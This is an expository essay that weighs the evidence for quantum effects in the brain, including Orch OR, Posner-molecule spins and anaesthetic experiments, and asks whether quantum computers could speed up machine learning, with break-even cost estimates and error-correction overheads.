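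A bigger problem with the revised figures is that Hagan and colleagues used the dipole moment of a single tubulin, but the 25-millisecond version of Orch OR needs 20 billion tubulins in one shared superposition. If the surroundings disturb each tubulin independently, the shared state should last about one 20-billionth as long, for the same reason that a million ions decohere a million times faster than one. The unshielded estimate would then drop below 10⁻¹⁴ seconds, and the shielded one below 10⁻¹¹. Error correction could in principle help. Hagan and colleagues suggest that spiral paths around the microtubule might provide it, but they don't describe how a cell would detect and reverse an error.

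They do identify a flaw in Tegmark's formula, which implies that superpositions last longer as the temperature rises. Physicists find the opposite, which is why many quantum devices must be kept extremely cold. But their own formula has the same flaw, as they acknowledge, so neither set of numbers is exact. In *Quantum Models of Mind*, Rosa and Faber disagreed with parts of both papers and concluded that decoherence rules out Orch OR but not every kind of quantum brain.

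Tegmark had tried to rule out the rest with a more general argument. Even if some unknown part of the brain protects its quantum states, he says, neurons will make it decohere as soon as it communicates with them. This is a good argument against a conscious state that is both quantum and spread across firing neurons. It is weaker against quantum computation, because the calculation only has to finish before that happens. A quantum computer in a laboratory also loses its superposition when it passes an answer to ordinary electronics.

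### Nuclear spins as qubits

In *Quantum Cognition* (2015), the physicist Matthew Fisher looked for a part of the brain where a quantum calculation might have time to finish. He chose the nuclei of phosphorus atoms, which have spin, a quantum property that makes them behave like tiny magnets. *Quantum effects in the brain* (2019) explains that phosphorus has the smallest possible nonzero spin, and that nuclei with larger spins decohere (lose their quantum behaviour) faster because electric fields disturb them. Tegmark's estimates depend on electric charges being in two places at once, so they don't apply to these spins.

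Fisher's mechanism has four steps:

1. Cells break down ATP, the molecule that carries their energy, and release pairs of joined phosphates.
2. An enzyme splits each pair. Fisher argues that this reaction depends on the spins, so the two phosphorus nuclei come out entangled, which means they share a single quantum state that can't be described one nucleus at a time.
3. The phosphates combine with calcium to form clusters called Posner molecules, each with six phosphorus nuclei inside. Fisher expects these clusters to protect the spins for a very long time by quantum standards.
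4. Neurons absorb the clusters. When two clusters bind and then fall apart, they release calcium, which makes a neuron more likely to pass on a signal. Entangled clusters in different neurons would make those neurons fire in a correlated way.

The third step is the weakest. Player and Hore (2018), in *Posner qubits*, modelled the magnetic interactions between nuclei inside a cluster. According to Ma and Wang, Player and Hore found that entanglement would last for a much shorter time than earlier estimates had suggested, and not for the seconds that Fisher's mechanism needs. Later calculations suggest that the clusters may be less symmetrical than Fisher assumed, or that calcium and phosphate may form different clusters altogether. Nobody has directly observed entangled spins in a Posner molecule, even in a test tube.

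Ma and Wang describe an experiment that went against the idea. Chen and colleagues lowered the calcium in the brains of anaesthetised mice, which deepened the anaesthesia, and then injected one of two calcium isotopes, versions of the element with different numbers of neutrons. Calcium-43 has nuclear spin and calcium-40 has none, so if entangled spins mattered, the two should have had different effects. Both reversed the deepening about equally well. Lithium isotopes do affect animals differently, but lithium acts on neurons in several ordinary ways, and no evidence links the difference to Posner molecules.

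Even if every step works, the result might not be computation. *Can biological quantum networks solve NP-hard problems?* (2019) argues that Fisher's spins might change the rates of some reactions in an otherwise classical brain, but would hardly provide anything like quantum computing. A quantum algorithm needs a controlled sequence of operations that makes wrong answers cancel. Fisher proposes a source of entanglement and a way to read it out, but much less about the operations between them.

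### Light in microtubules

Experiments on microtubules have given supporters of Orch OR some encouragement. Tubulin contains tryptophan, an amino acid that absorbs ultraviolet light and re-emits some of it. *Ultraviolet superradiance from mega-networks of tryptophan in biological architectures* (Babcock, Montes-Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) studied whether many tryptophans can act together through superradiance, in which a group of molecules shares one packet of energy and releases it as light much faster than a single molecule would.

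Their model predicted that microtubules should glow more efficiently than separate tubulins. To test this, they shone ultraviolet light on tryptophan, tubulin and microtubules in a salt solution and measured how much of the absorbed light each sample re-emitted. At a wavelength of 280 nanometres, tubulin re-emitted 10.6% and microtubules 17.6%. At 295 nanometres, where only tryptophan absorbs, the figures were 10.9% and 14.7%. The microtubule figures are midpoints between upper and lower limits, because the samples also scattered light.

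This is reasonable evidence of a quantum optical effect, but not of quantum computation. The samples contained no neurons, and nothing in the experiment stored or processed information. Babcock and colleagues speculate that nerve fibres might use such light for very fast signalling, but they also write that their results reveal "fundamental challenges" for sending quantum information at body-like temperatures. In the model, heat removed most of the benefit of size, so going from 10,000 to 100,000 tryptophans in a bundle of microtubules made the glow only about 1% more efficient.

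Another team measured how far absorbed energy travels along a microtubule. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* gives the distance as 6.6 nanometres, falling to 5.8 with the anaesthetic isoflurane and 5.6 with another anaesthetic, etomidate. A tubulin unit is about 8 nanometres long, so the energy travels less than the length of one of the billions of tubulins that would have to be connected under Orch OR. Supporters of the theory see the anaesthetics' effect as a link between anaesthesia and quantum effects, but the team attributes it to a change in how the surrounding material screens electric forces.

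Ma and Wang accept 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶ seconds as a reasonable range for coherence in microtubules, based partly on experiments like this one. That range seems generous, because energy can stay in a molecule for 10⁻⁸ seconds after its superposition has gone. Their summary of the argument between Tegmark and Hagan also gives figures that don't match the original papers. *Quantum Information Flow in Microtubule Tryptophan Networks* (2026) simulated the tryptophans directly over picoseconds, or trillionths of a second. In a perfectly regular microtubule, the brightest quantum state spread over the whole structure. When the simulation included realistic irregularities, the state broke into small fragments.

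### Rats, mice and anaesthetics

If isoflurane causes unconsciousness by acting on microtubules, a drug that stabilises microtubules should delay that effect. Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this on eight male rats in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*. They put each rat in a chamber with 4% isoflurane and timed how long it took to lose the ability to turn itself over when placed on its back. After several sessions, they injected the rats with epothilone B, a microtubule stabiliser of a type used against cancer, and ran more sessions. The people doing the timing didn't know which injections contained the drug.

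The rats took 69 seconds longer on average after the drug, and seven of the eight showed an increase. But every drug session came after the control sessions, so the rats might have become used to isoflurane. Khan and colleagues estimated that tolerance could explain at most about 40 seconds. When they left out eight outlying sessions, however, the drug's apparent effect shrank to between 13 and 43 seconds, which tolerance could almost fully explain. They also repeatedly anaesthetised four rats without the drug, and by the end of that longer series, those rats took 69 seconds longer too. A control group given only dummy injections on the same schedule would have separated the drug's effect from tolerance.

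A mouse experiment in 2025 gave mixed results. *Microtubule-modulating drugs alter sensitivity to isoflurane in mice* (Li, You and colleagues) measured the concentration of isoflurane at which half the mice lost the same reflex. Twelve mice received epothilone D, a close relative of the rat drug, every day for two weeks. They needed only 0.75% isoflurane, compared with 0.97% for 12 mice given salt water, so the drug made them easier to anaesthetise. Paclitaxel, which also stabilises microtubules, had a small effect in the other direction (1.05% against 0.98%). Neither drug significantly changed how long the mice took to go under.

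Supporters have described the mouse study too favourably. *Conscious active inference II*, from the laboratory that ran the rat experiment, says it "dramatically confirmed" that microtubule drugs interact with isoflurane, and Ma and Wang say it broadly replicated the effect. The drugs did interact with isoflurane, but Orch OR predicts that stabilising microtubules makes anaesthesia harder, and the drug most similar to the one used in rats made it easier. The mouse study also used a different species, drug and dosing schedule, so the rat result still needs a strict repeat.

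Neither study shows a quantum effect, let alone quantum computation. Microtubules carry supplies along nerve fibres and help connections between neurons change, so a drug that alters them could affect anaesthesia through ordinary biology. Isoflurane also has other targets. *Isoflurane activates the type 1 ryanodine receptor to induce anesthesia in mice* presents evidence for one, a protein that releases calcium inside cells. The researchers bred mice with a version of the protein that isoflurane can't activate, and report that these mice resist the anaesthetic.

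Xenon, an anaesthetic gas whose isotopes are chemically almost identical, gives the most interesting hint that quantum effects matter in the brain. *Testing the Conjecture That Quantum Processes Create Conscious Experience* (Neven, Zalcman and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2018 experiment in which researchers gave four groups of mice a different xenon isotope each. The two isotopes with nuclear spin were about 30% less potent than the two without it. *Radical pairs may play a role in xenon-induced general anesthesia* (Smith, Zadeh Haghighi and colleagues, 2021) lists the concentrations at which the mice lost their righting reflex as 70% and 72% for the isotopes without spin, and 99% and 105% for those with it. A concentration above 100% is impossible at normal pressure, so the 105% figure must depend on extrapolation or raised pressure.

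If the result holds up, it would be good evidence that nuclear spin affects anaesthesia, which is a quantum effect, but not that the brain performs quantum computation. Smith and colleagues explain the result with radical pairs, which are pairs of molecules that each have an unpaired electron. The spins of those electrons help determine which chemical reaction follows, and a nearby nucleus with spin can alter them. Such a reaction can change the amount of some chemical in a neuron without any qubits or algorithm. Neven and colleagues also qualify the result with "if confirmed".

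A claim to have detected entanglement in living people has weaker support. Kerskens and López-Pérez reported in 2022 that a specially designed brain scan picked up signals in time with the heartbeat, which they took as a sign of entangled spins. A critic replied that blood flow and the small movements of the brain with each heartbeat could produce similar signals. Ma and Wang say no independent team has published a confirmation.

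### From brains to machines

There is no good evidence that the brain is a quantum computer. Even if it were one, intelligent machines would not necessarily need qubits, because a machine can often do the same job by a different method. For example, birds may sense the Earth's magnetic field through quantum effects in radical pairs in their eyes, but a compass detects the field with a magnetised needle and needs no radical pairs.

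The necessity claim also requires that no ordinary method can do what the brain's qubits do with a practical amount of computing. Neurobiology alone can't show that, because the question is about algorithms. Ordinary AI already writes programs and proves theorems without copying the brain's chemistry, so at least those abilities don't depend on it.

The exception is exact brain emulation, which means simulating a brain's parts closely enough to reproduce what they do. Here the machine has to use the brain's own method. If neurons are classical, a program can represent each one by a list of numbers, such as its voltage and the strength of its connections. Doubling the number of neurons then about doubles the computation, provided each neuron has the same number of connections. Tegmark concluded from his calculations that nothing is fundamentally wrong with simulating the brain this way.

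Entanglement could make the required computing resources grow much faster. Ten of Fisher's Posner molecules contain 60 phosphorus spins. If all 60 shared one entangled state, describing it fully would take 2⁶⁰ amplitudes, or about 18 exabytes of memory, and each extra molecule would multiply that by 64. A quantum computer could store the same state in one logical qubit per spin, so it might be the only practical machine for this job.

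The computing resources a simulation needs depend on how the spins are entangled, not just on whether they are. If the same 60 spins were entangled only in separate pairs, 30 lists of four amplitudes would describe them completely. If the spins lose their entanglement quickly, the program can ignore most of it. And if quantum effects only change the speed of a chemical reaction, as in the radical-pair explanation of xenon, researchers can measure the speed and put that one number into the program.

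Developers who only want a capable machine can avoid the problem, because they don't need to reproduce anyone's exact thoughts. Copying a particular person is harder, and would be harder still if their memories were stored in quantum states, since nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. But memories can last for decades and survive general anaesthesia, so the brain presumably stores them in something much more stable than a superposition.

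## What quantum computers could add to machine learning

Even if brains are classical, engineers could use quantum computers to build better AI. A modern AI model is a neural network, a long chain of calculations with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time until the network's outputs fit the examples. Most of the computation in training and running a network is multiplying large matrices, which are grids of numbers. A quantum computer would help if it could do this more efficiently, or make it unnecessary, at the sizes AI developers need.

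### What quantum algorithms can save

Grover's algorithm, the most widely applicable quantum method, searches N possibilities in about √N steps. It starts with a superposition in which every possibility has amplitude 1/√N. Each round first flips the sign of the right answer's amplitude, which puts it below the average. The round then reflects every amplitude about the average, which leaves the right answer's amplitude about 2/√N larger than before the round and the others slightly smaller. After about 0.8√N rounds, a measurement almost certainly gives the right answer. For a million possibilities, that means about 800 rounds, while checking them one by one takes 500,000 tries on average.

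The comparison assumes a blind search, in which each test shows only whether one possibility is right. In *Of course Grover's algorithm offers a quantum advantage!*, Aaronson responds to a preprint's claim to match Grover's algorithm on an ordinary computer. The preprint's method examined the circuit that does the testing, so it wasn't a blind search. Aaronson agrees that such methods sometimes do better, and that the overhead of correcting errors could cancel Grover's advantage in practice.

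Training a neural network is also a guided search. After each test, the training program calculates which way to move every weight, a method known as gradient descent. For a tiny network with 1,000 weights and two possible values for each, Grover's algorithm would need about 2⁵⁰⁰ steps to find the best setting by blind search. Gradient descent doesn't guarantee the best setting, but it routinely finds good ones for networks with billions of weights.

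Quantum computers can offer much larger speedups on problems with the right structure. Shor's algorithm factors a number by finding how often a hidden pattern repeats, and a quantum computer can simulate a molecule efficiently because both follow quantum mechanics. Machine learning rarely requires factoring numbers or simulating molecules. The HHL algorithm, named after Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd, looks more useful because it solves systems of linear equations, and many methods of fitting a model to data require solving such a system.

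Write the system as Ax = b, with n equations. Leaving out the factors for accuracy, a good ordinary method takes about n·s·κ steps and HHL takes about log(n)·s·κ. Here s is the largest number of nonzero entries in any row of A, and κ, the condition number, measures how much a small error in b can grow in x. For a trillion equations, HHL replaces a factor of a trillion with about 40. Gundlach, Kukina and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap*, list the conditions for this saving:

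- The computer can load b into a superposition quickly.
- Both s and κ stay small, growing no faster than a power of log n.
- The user wants only a summary of x, such as one weighted total.
- A is not "low-rank", meaning that a few underlying patterns don't explain nearly all of it.

Quantum computers can also save memory, but Holevo's bound limits this to tasks that need a short answer from a lot of data.

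### Getting data in and answers out

Most quantum algorithms for learning need to look up many data items in superposition. Quantum random access memory (QRAM) is a proposed device for doing this. Given a superposition of addresses j, it attaches the item mⱼ stored at each one:

Σ αⱼ|j⟩|0⟩ → Σ αⱼ|j⟩|mⱼ⟩.

If a lookup takes as many steps as there are items, most quantum algorithms lose their advantage. The leading design, bucket-brigade QRAM, arranges switches in a tree and uses an item's address to choose a path down it. A lookup among a trillion items passes through only about 40 levels, but the tree contains about a trillion switches, and correcting errors in all of them would take time proportional to their number.

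QRAM could work without error correction if its switches had low enough error rates. According to Gundlach and colleagues, a Grover search makes about √N lookups, so each switch needs an error rate below 1/√N, and lower still to allow for the depth of the tree. For a trillion items, that means less than one error in a million operations, while today's error rates are between one in a thousand and one in a hundred. HHL and many learning algorithms make far fewer lookups, so they tolerate much higher error rates. Even so, QRAM might be practical only up to about a trillion items, and a fault-tolerant version could be as hard to build as the quantum computer itself.

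Getting the answer out is a separate problem, because HHL leaves x in the amplitudes of a quantum state and each measurement reveals only a little about it. Reading all n entries takes at least about n runs, which brings back the factor of n that HHL was supposed to remove. One proposal for training very wide networks would avoid this by reading out only the trained network's answer to a question. The weights are never read out, so the network couldn't be copied to an ordinary chip.

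### How Tang matched a quantum algorithm

Researchers sometimes find that a quantum algorithm's speed doesn't come from its quantum part. In 2016 Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash published a quantum algorithm for recommending products, such as films on Netflix. Its running time grew only as a power of the logarithm of the numbers of users and products, while every method then known for ordinary computers was exponentially slower.

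In *Customers who liked this quantum recommendation engine might also like its dequantization*, Aaronson describes asking an undergraduate, Ewin Tang, to prove that no ordinary algorithm could match a quantum algorithm for making recommendations. Tang tried for a year, and in 2018, aged 18, published an ordinary algorithm that matched it.

Both algorithms assume that the table of ratings is low-rank. A table for a million users and 100,000 films has 100 billion entries, but if ten factors explain everyone's tastes, about 11 million numbers describe the whole table. Both also assume that the known ratings are already stored in a tree, where each branch records the sum of the squared ratings below it.

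The quantum algorithm uses this tree to load ratings into a superposition. An ordinary computer can walk down the same tree, choosing branches at random in proportion to their totals, so it picks large ratings more often than small ones. This gives it the same random samples a quantum computer would get by measuring the superposition. Tang showed that a small sample of the table chosen this way is enough to make good recommendations.

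Dequantisation means finding an ordinary algorithm that nearly matches a quantum one, given comparable access to the data. The guaranteed running time of Tang's algorithm included powers as high as 33, which is too slow to be practical, although Aaronson expected the algorithm to run much faster than that. Other researchers have since extended the approach to low-rank linear equations, so HHL's advantage depends on the matrix not being low-rank.

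### Why speed-ups need structure

Some quantum speed-ups cannot be dequantised, because mathematicians have proved that any ordinary method must read exponentially more of the input. A theorem from November 2026, which Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had conjectured more than 15 years earlier, shows that such speed-ups need special inputs. The company Physical Superintelligence (PSI) found the proof with a research system running an unreleased Anthropic model and formalised it in Lean.

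The theorem is about polynomials of degree d whose inputs are bits and whose value always lies between 0 and 1. A bit's influence measures how much the value changes, on average, when that bit flips. If the value varies appreciably from one input to another, then at least one bit has an influence of 1/poly(d) or more, where poly(d) is some fixed power of d that doesn't depend on the number of input bits.

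A quantum algorithm that makes T lookups answers "yes" with a probability given by a polynomial of degree at most 2T. An ordinary computer can find the most influential input bit, read it, and repeat the process with the simpler polynomial that remains. After a number of reads that is a fixed power of T, the polynomial hardly varies for most inputs, so the ordinary computer can predict the quantum computer's answer.

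The theorem therefore rules out exponential savings in lookups for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) explains that this doesn't affect Shor's algorithm, because factoring involves a repeating pattern that random inputs almost never have. The theorem also allows smaller savings such as Grover's, and it doesn't limit savings in memory. Aaronson says in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that most experts never believed in the speed-ups the theorem excludes, and that it won't change how anyone builds quantum computers.

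Training data such as text and photographs aren't random. They are full of patterns, which is why networks can learn from them, so the theorem doesn't rule out an exponential saving in machine learning. But the saving would require patterns that interference can exploit. *The Virtuous Cycle of Quantum-Classical Machine Learning* (Tomašev, McClean and Bausch, 2026), a review by researchers at Google, observes that many real problems don't appear "sufficiently quantum shaped".

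### The break-even point

A quantum algorithm that takes fewer steps than a classical one can still take longer overall if each step is slow enough. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, for the same money, an AI chip does about 10¹³ times as many operations as a quantum computer. A dollar rents an Nvidia H100 for 15 to 30 minutes, enough for about 10¹⁸ operations. It rents a superconducting quantum processor for less than a second, which they estimate is enough for about 10⁵ logical operations after allowing for error correction.

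A square-root speed-up pays off only when the saving exceeds this slowdown. The break-even size for a search is where

10¹³ × √N = N, so √N = 10¹³ and N = 10²⁶.

At that size, either machine would cost about $100 million to run. Machine learning has no search close to that large. Developers search for good training settings, such as how far to move the weights at each step, but the largest such search that Gundlach and colleagues know of tried several hundred combinations. They find that Grover's algorithm would need about 10²⁴ combinations to have an advantage, even after allowing for future improvements in hardware. The algorithm also fails easily when the test is noisy, as it would be here, because two training runs with the same settings often give slightly different results.

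For multiplying two N-by-N matrices, they compare about N³ steps on an ordinary computer with N² on a quantum one, so the break-even point is

10¹³ × N² = N³, or N = 10¹³.

Llama 3 405B, a large language model from Meta, has a width of about 16,000, so its matrices are roughly 600 million times too narrow for the quantum computer to be faster. At the rates above, an H100 would multiply two matrices of that width in about two milliseconds, while the quantum computer would take about 45 minutes. The quantum estimate assumes a working QRAM and ignores the extra steps needed for an accurate answer.

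The table applies the same slowdown to four tasks. Attention is the part of a language model that compares every token (a word or piece of a word) with every other. The quantum attention method works only if each token has strong links to just a few others. Clustering sorts data into groups of similar items.

| Task | Ordinary steps | Quantum steps | Break-even N | N in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
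| Searching training settings | N | √N | 10²⁶ | Hundreds |
| Attention over N tokens | N² | N¹·⁵ | 10²⁶ | About 10⁶ |
| Multiplying N-by-N matrices | N³ | N² | 10¹³ | About 10⁴ |
| Clustering N data points | N | log N | 5 × 10¹⁴ | About 10¹³ |

Clustering comes closest to a practical quantum speedup. Developers use it to remove duplicates from training data, and the largest language datasets already contain about 10¹³ tokens. If these datasets doubled in size every year, in about six years they would pass the size at which the quantum method breaks even with classical ones. But the quantum method needs data that fall into clear groups, and a QRAM at least ten times larger than the practical limit of about a trillion items.

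It has since become harder for quantum computers to beat ordinary computers at matrix multiplication. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, reports that OpenAI proved in October 2026 that ordinary computers can do it in about N^(9/4) steps, and proved in November that they can't do better. The following calculation adapts one that Gundlach and colleagues published before these results. Setting 10¹³ × N² equal to N^(9/4) gives N^(1/4) = 10¹³, so N = 10⁵², which is more rows than the Earth has atoms.

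That figure ignores constant factors, and the methods that are fastest in theory have always been impractical on real chips, so N³ is still the better guide in practice. The November proof is also slightly good news for quantum computing. Many researchers had expected the ordinary exponent to fall to 2, which would have removed the quantum advantage even in theory.

Some proposed methods could speed up training much more. Junyu Liu and colleagues suggested in 2024 that a quantum computer could run t training steps on a network of n weights in time proportional to t times a power of log n. In the simplest case, loading the weights once and then training takes about n + t·log(n) operations, while updating every weight at every step on an ordinary computer takes about t·n. For a trillion weights and a million steps, the totals are about 10¹² and 10¹⁸, a millionfold reduction.

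A slowdown of 10¹³ more than cancels the quantum method's advantage. Even without counting loading, the remaining 4 × 10⁷ quantum steps would be equivalent to 4 × 10²⁰ ordinary ones, 400 times as many as ordinary training takes. (Both totals leave out the batch of examples that each step processes.) The method also requires small training steps and a network in which each neuron has only a few connections, whereas a neuron in Llama 3 405B has thousands. Gundlach and colleagues say they are "highly skeptical" of exponential savings that come with such complicated conditions.

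They conclude that quantum computers won't meaningfully affect deep learning in the next decade or two without a breakthrough. The weakest part of their case is the price estimate, which they had to extrapolate from a processor with 27 error-prone qubits because nobody sells time on a large fault-tolerant machine. But their conclusion would hold even if the estimate were far too high. If the slowdown were a thousand times smaller, the break-even sizes would still be 10²⁰ for search and 10¹⁰ for matrices. For quantum computers to break even on matrices as wide as Llama's, the slowdown would have to fall from 10¹³ to about 16,000.

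They acknowledge other limits too. Their model is based on trends in superconducting qubits, and light-based machines could be much faster. Ordinary AI chips could stop improving in the 2030s. The model also covers only algorithms with known running times. Deep learning succeeded by experiment long before anyone could explain why it worked so well, and large quantum computers would let researchers experiment in the same way.

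### Learning from data without storing it

The best evidence that quantum computers could help with ordinary data is about how much memory a computer needs, so the break-even calculation doesn't apply to it. In *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data*, Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (2026) found a way to do without QRAM. They argue that the ordinary processors needed to keep a QRAM running could often solve the whole problem without a quantum computer.

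Their method, quantum oracle sketching, uses examples that arrive one at a time. Suppose there are 1,000 items, each labelled yes or no, and a quantum algorithm needs an operation that flips the sign of every "yes" item's amplitude. Amplitudes are complex numbers, so each has a direction as well as a size, and turning one through 180 degrees flips its sign. With 100,000 random examples, the method works like this:

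1. Take the next example, which consists of an item and its label.
2. If the label is yes, turn that item's amplitude by 1.8 degrees. If it is no, do nothing.
3. Throw the example away and go back to the first step.
4. By the end, each item has come up about 100 times, so the "yes" amplitudes have turned through about 180 degrees and the others haven't moved.

The result is only approximate, because an item that happens to come up 110 times turns through 198 degrees. Random operations like these would normally ruin a superposition unless the number of examples grew with the square of the number of items. Here each turn affects only one item's amplitude, so errors on different items don't build on each other, and N items need only about N/ε examples for an error of ε. An algorithm that uses the operation Q times needs each use to be Q times as accurate, so it takes about NQ²/ε examples in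 total.

Zhao and colleagues extend this from labels to vectors and matrices, then run quantum algorithms for linear equations on the result. To get the answer out, they take random measurements and use them to build a small ordinary model that can classify new cases without the quantum computer.

They prove that this saves an exponential amount of memory. Suppose a computer must classify N items, each with D features. A quantum computer whose size grows only as a power of log D can learn to do this from roughly N examples, and no ordinary computer with memory proportional to D^0.99 can. The proof doesn't depend on any unproven conjecture, so it would hold even if quantum computers turned out to be no faster than ordinary ones.

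The proof relies on the limited memory of an ordinary computer. In the hardest cases, each useful piece of information is spread over blocks of about N examples, so the computer has to carry information from one block to the next. With S bits of memory and M examples, it can carry at most about S × M/N bits in total. If the task requires K bits, then S must be at least about K × N/M. The quantum method uses about NQ² examples, so an ordinary computer given the same number needs at least about K/Q² bits of memory. Zhao and colleagues chose a problem in which K is nearly as large as N but Q stays constant. The result doesn't conflict with the Aaronson-Ambainis theorem, because the problem's inputs contain a hidden correlation that random data almost never have.

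Real data may be easier than these specially built cases, so they also tested the idea on film reviews from the Internet Movie Database and on gene activity in about 68,000 blood cells. The task for the reviews was to tell favourable from unfavourable with a linear model, which gives each word a score and adds up the scores. One task for the cells was to find the combination of genes that varies most from cell to cell.

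The quantum method needed fewer than 60 logical qubits. Ordinary methods that process a stream of examples needed about 10,000 times as many stored numbers to do equally well, and methods that store the whole dataset needed about a million times as many. More advanced streaming methods, which track the most informative words or genes, improved accuracy by at most seven percentage points and still needed thousands of times more memory.

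The qubit count is small because it depends on logarithms. For N reviews and D different words, the method uses about

2·log₂(N + 2D) + log₂(s + 1) + 3

qubits, with each logarithm rounded up, where s is the largest number of nonzero entries in any row or column of the data. With 50,000 reviews, 100,000 words and an s of 30,000, that comes to 54. Doubling the number of words adds only two more.

Zhao and colleagues ran these tests on ordinary computers. They proved that their method reaches the same answer as the standard linear one, so they calculated that answer and counted the qubits a quantum computer would need. They didn't compare their method with programs designed specifically for film reviews, which might use less memory.

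The memory saving also matters less than the ratios make it seem. Sixty million numbers are a million times as many as 60 qubits, but at four bytes each they take up 240 megabytes, which fits easily on a phone. The method doesn't save time either, because the quantum computer has to process every example. Zhao and colleagues accept that an ordinary computer with enough memory would take a similar number of steps and might well finish sooner. At 20,000 logical operations a second, roughly the speed that Gundlach and colleagues assume, one operation on each of 10¹³ tokens would take about 16 years. Many of the operations can be done in any order, so running them in parallel might shorten this considerably.

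Hagar makes a similar criticism in *Quantum Computers Could Revolutionize AI*, calling the result a memory compression rather than a speed-up. Hagar also objects that Zhao and colleagues set running time aside when they extrapolate to hundreds of qubits. This objection is fair because the amount of data grows exponentially with the number of qubits. *Unleashing the Advantage of Quantum AI*, a Quantum Frontiers blog post about the research, says that 300 logical qubits could outperform an ordinary computer made from every atom in the observable universe, but also that this would take a universe-sized dataset and as much processing time.

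The method would be most useful where data arrive faster than anyone can store them. The Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, produces petabytes an hour, and its operators keep perhaps one event in 100,000. A quantum computer that could keep up with the data might learn from the events they now throw away.

The theorems cover linear models, whereas language models pass data through many layers with nonlinear steps between them. According to Quantum Frontiers, the results don't yet imply any immediate use for large language models. Tomašev and colleagues make a more speculative suggestion, that a module of fewer than 300 logical qubits could record everything that ever passes through a language model. Users could ask only a limited number of questions about the record, and only certain kinds. The module would be a remarkable memory aid, but ordinary computers can already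 give a model notes to search.

### Neural networks made of qubits

Researchers can also build the network itself out of quantum operations. A quantum neural network is a circuit with adjustable settings, such as the angle through which it rotates each qubit. An ordinary computer compares the circuit's measured outputs with the examples and adjusts the settings, much as it would adjust the weights in a conventional neural network.

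Training these circuits is often impractical because of barren plateaus, regions where changing any setting makes almost no difference to the result. In many designs, the slope that training follows shrinks exponentially as qubits are added. If it halved with each extra qubit, it would be about 10⁻¹⁵ at 50 qubits, and detecting it would take around 10³⁰ measurements because their results are random. Many designs also have huge numbers of local minima, where every small change makes the circuit worse although much better settings exist elsewhere.

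Some designs avoid the plateaus, but ordinary computers can often simulate them. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of quantum convolutional networks, which borrow their layout from image-recognition software. Their slopes shrink much more slowly, but an ordinary computer can simulate them efficiently once it has suitable measurements of the data. For a while it seemed that every trainable quantum network might be possible to simulate in this way.

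*Generative quantum advantage for classical and quantum problems* (Huang, Broughton and colleagues, 2025) reports exceptions. Its quantum models are generative, meaning they learn from examples to produce new ones, as a language model does with text. An ordinary computer can train these models efficiently but, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, can't efficiently run them to produce new examples, so that step needs a quantum computer.

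Huang and colleagues break the training into small pieces. Each input to the model is a string of bits, and inputs with more zeros make the model's output harder for an ordinary computer to reproduce. The training examples include easier inputs as well as the hardest one, and from them an ordinary computer can learn the settings of small parts of the circuit separately. This avoids both barren plateaus and the proliferation of local minima. They tested the approach on a processor with 68 physical qubits, and used data from an earlier 67-qubit experiment to estimate how it performs beyond what ordinary computers can simulate.

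These models produce strings of bits whose pattern comes from a quantum circuit. Nobody has shown that text, images or other everyday data have such patterns, and Tomašev and colleagues say that a substantial gap to practical use remains. Language models on ordinary chips already write fluent text, so ordinary computers can produce whatever patterns fluent writing requires.

Tomašev and colleagues also point out that a quantum computer can run any ordinary neural network, after some conversion, and add quantum operations to it. If training can switch those operations off when they don't help, the combined network should never give worse answers than the original. But it could take vastly longer to run, because the ordinary part would run on much slower hardware.

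Quantum computers have a clearer advantage when the data are quantum. A quantum computer that receives quantum states directly from a sensor or an experiment can learn some of their properties from exponentially fewer samples than measuring each state separately would require. This could matter a great deal in physics and chemistry, but most mental work starts from words, pictures and numbers rather than quantum states.

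Tomašev and colleagues expect the first practical benefit to come from training data produced by quantum computers. Some molecules and materials are hard both to simulate on ordinary computers and to measure in a laboratory. A quantum computer could calculate their properties, and developers could add the results to the training data of a chemistry model that runs on ordinary chips.

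## When large quantum computers will arrive

If machine intelligence needs quantum computers, it can't arrive before they do. The physicist John Preskill said in a December 2025 talk, *Quantum computing in the second quantum century* (Quantum Frontiers), that today's quantum computers can run calculations with thousands of two-qubit operations, but that a wide range of scientific and commercial uses would take billions or trillions.

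### Turning physical qubits into logical ones

Closing that gap requires better physical qubits, fewer physical qubits per logical qubit, faster operations and faster decoding. A decoder is an ordinary program that uses the results of the error checks to identify what went wrong.

Error correction needs extra qubits, which can fail too, so it helps only if the physical error rate p is below a threshold p_th. Below the threshold, the logical error rate p_L follows

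p_L ∝ (p/p_th)^((d+1)/2).

Here d is the code's distance, which determines how many errors the code can correct at once. It can correct one error at distance 3, two at distance 5 and three at distance 7. Each increase of two in d divides the logical error rate by p_th/p, a ratio written as Λ. At distance 7 the exponent is 4, so halving the physical error rate divides the logical error rate by 16.

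Helios, a machine made by the company Quantinuum, shows how many physical qubits this protection requires. It has 98, each a charged atom held in a trap. In *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026) used a code that needs (3d² − 1)/2 physical qubits for each logical one. About half of them hold the data and the rest check for errors.

| Distance | Physical qubits per logical qubit | Logical qubits tested at once | Logical errors per cycle of checks |
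|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 6 | 1 in 1,800 |
| 5 | 37 | 2 | 1 in 26,000 |
| 7 | 73 | 1 | 1 in 200,000 |

So a 98-qubit machine has room for only one well-protected logical qubit. The last error rate is a rough estimate because it comes from three failures in 29,000 runs of 20 cycles each.

Errors fell about twelvefold with each step, so Λ was about 12. If that trend continued, a calculation that needs an error rate of one in 100 million cycles would require distance 13 in Helios's design, or 253 physical qubits per logical qubit. The chip Google used to demonstrate error correction in 2024 had a Λ of 2.14, and the same extrapolation gives distance 39, or about 3,000 physical qubits per logical qubit. For 200 logical qubits, Helios's design would need about 50,000 physical qubits and Google's about 600,000.

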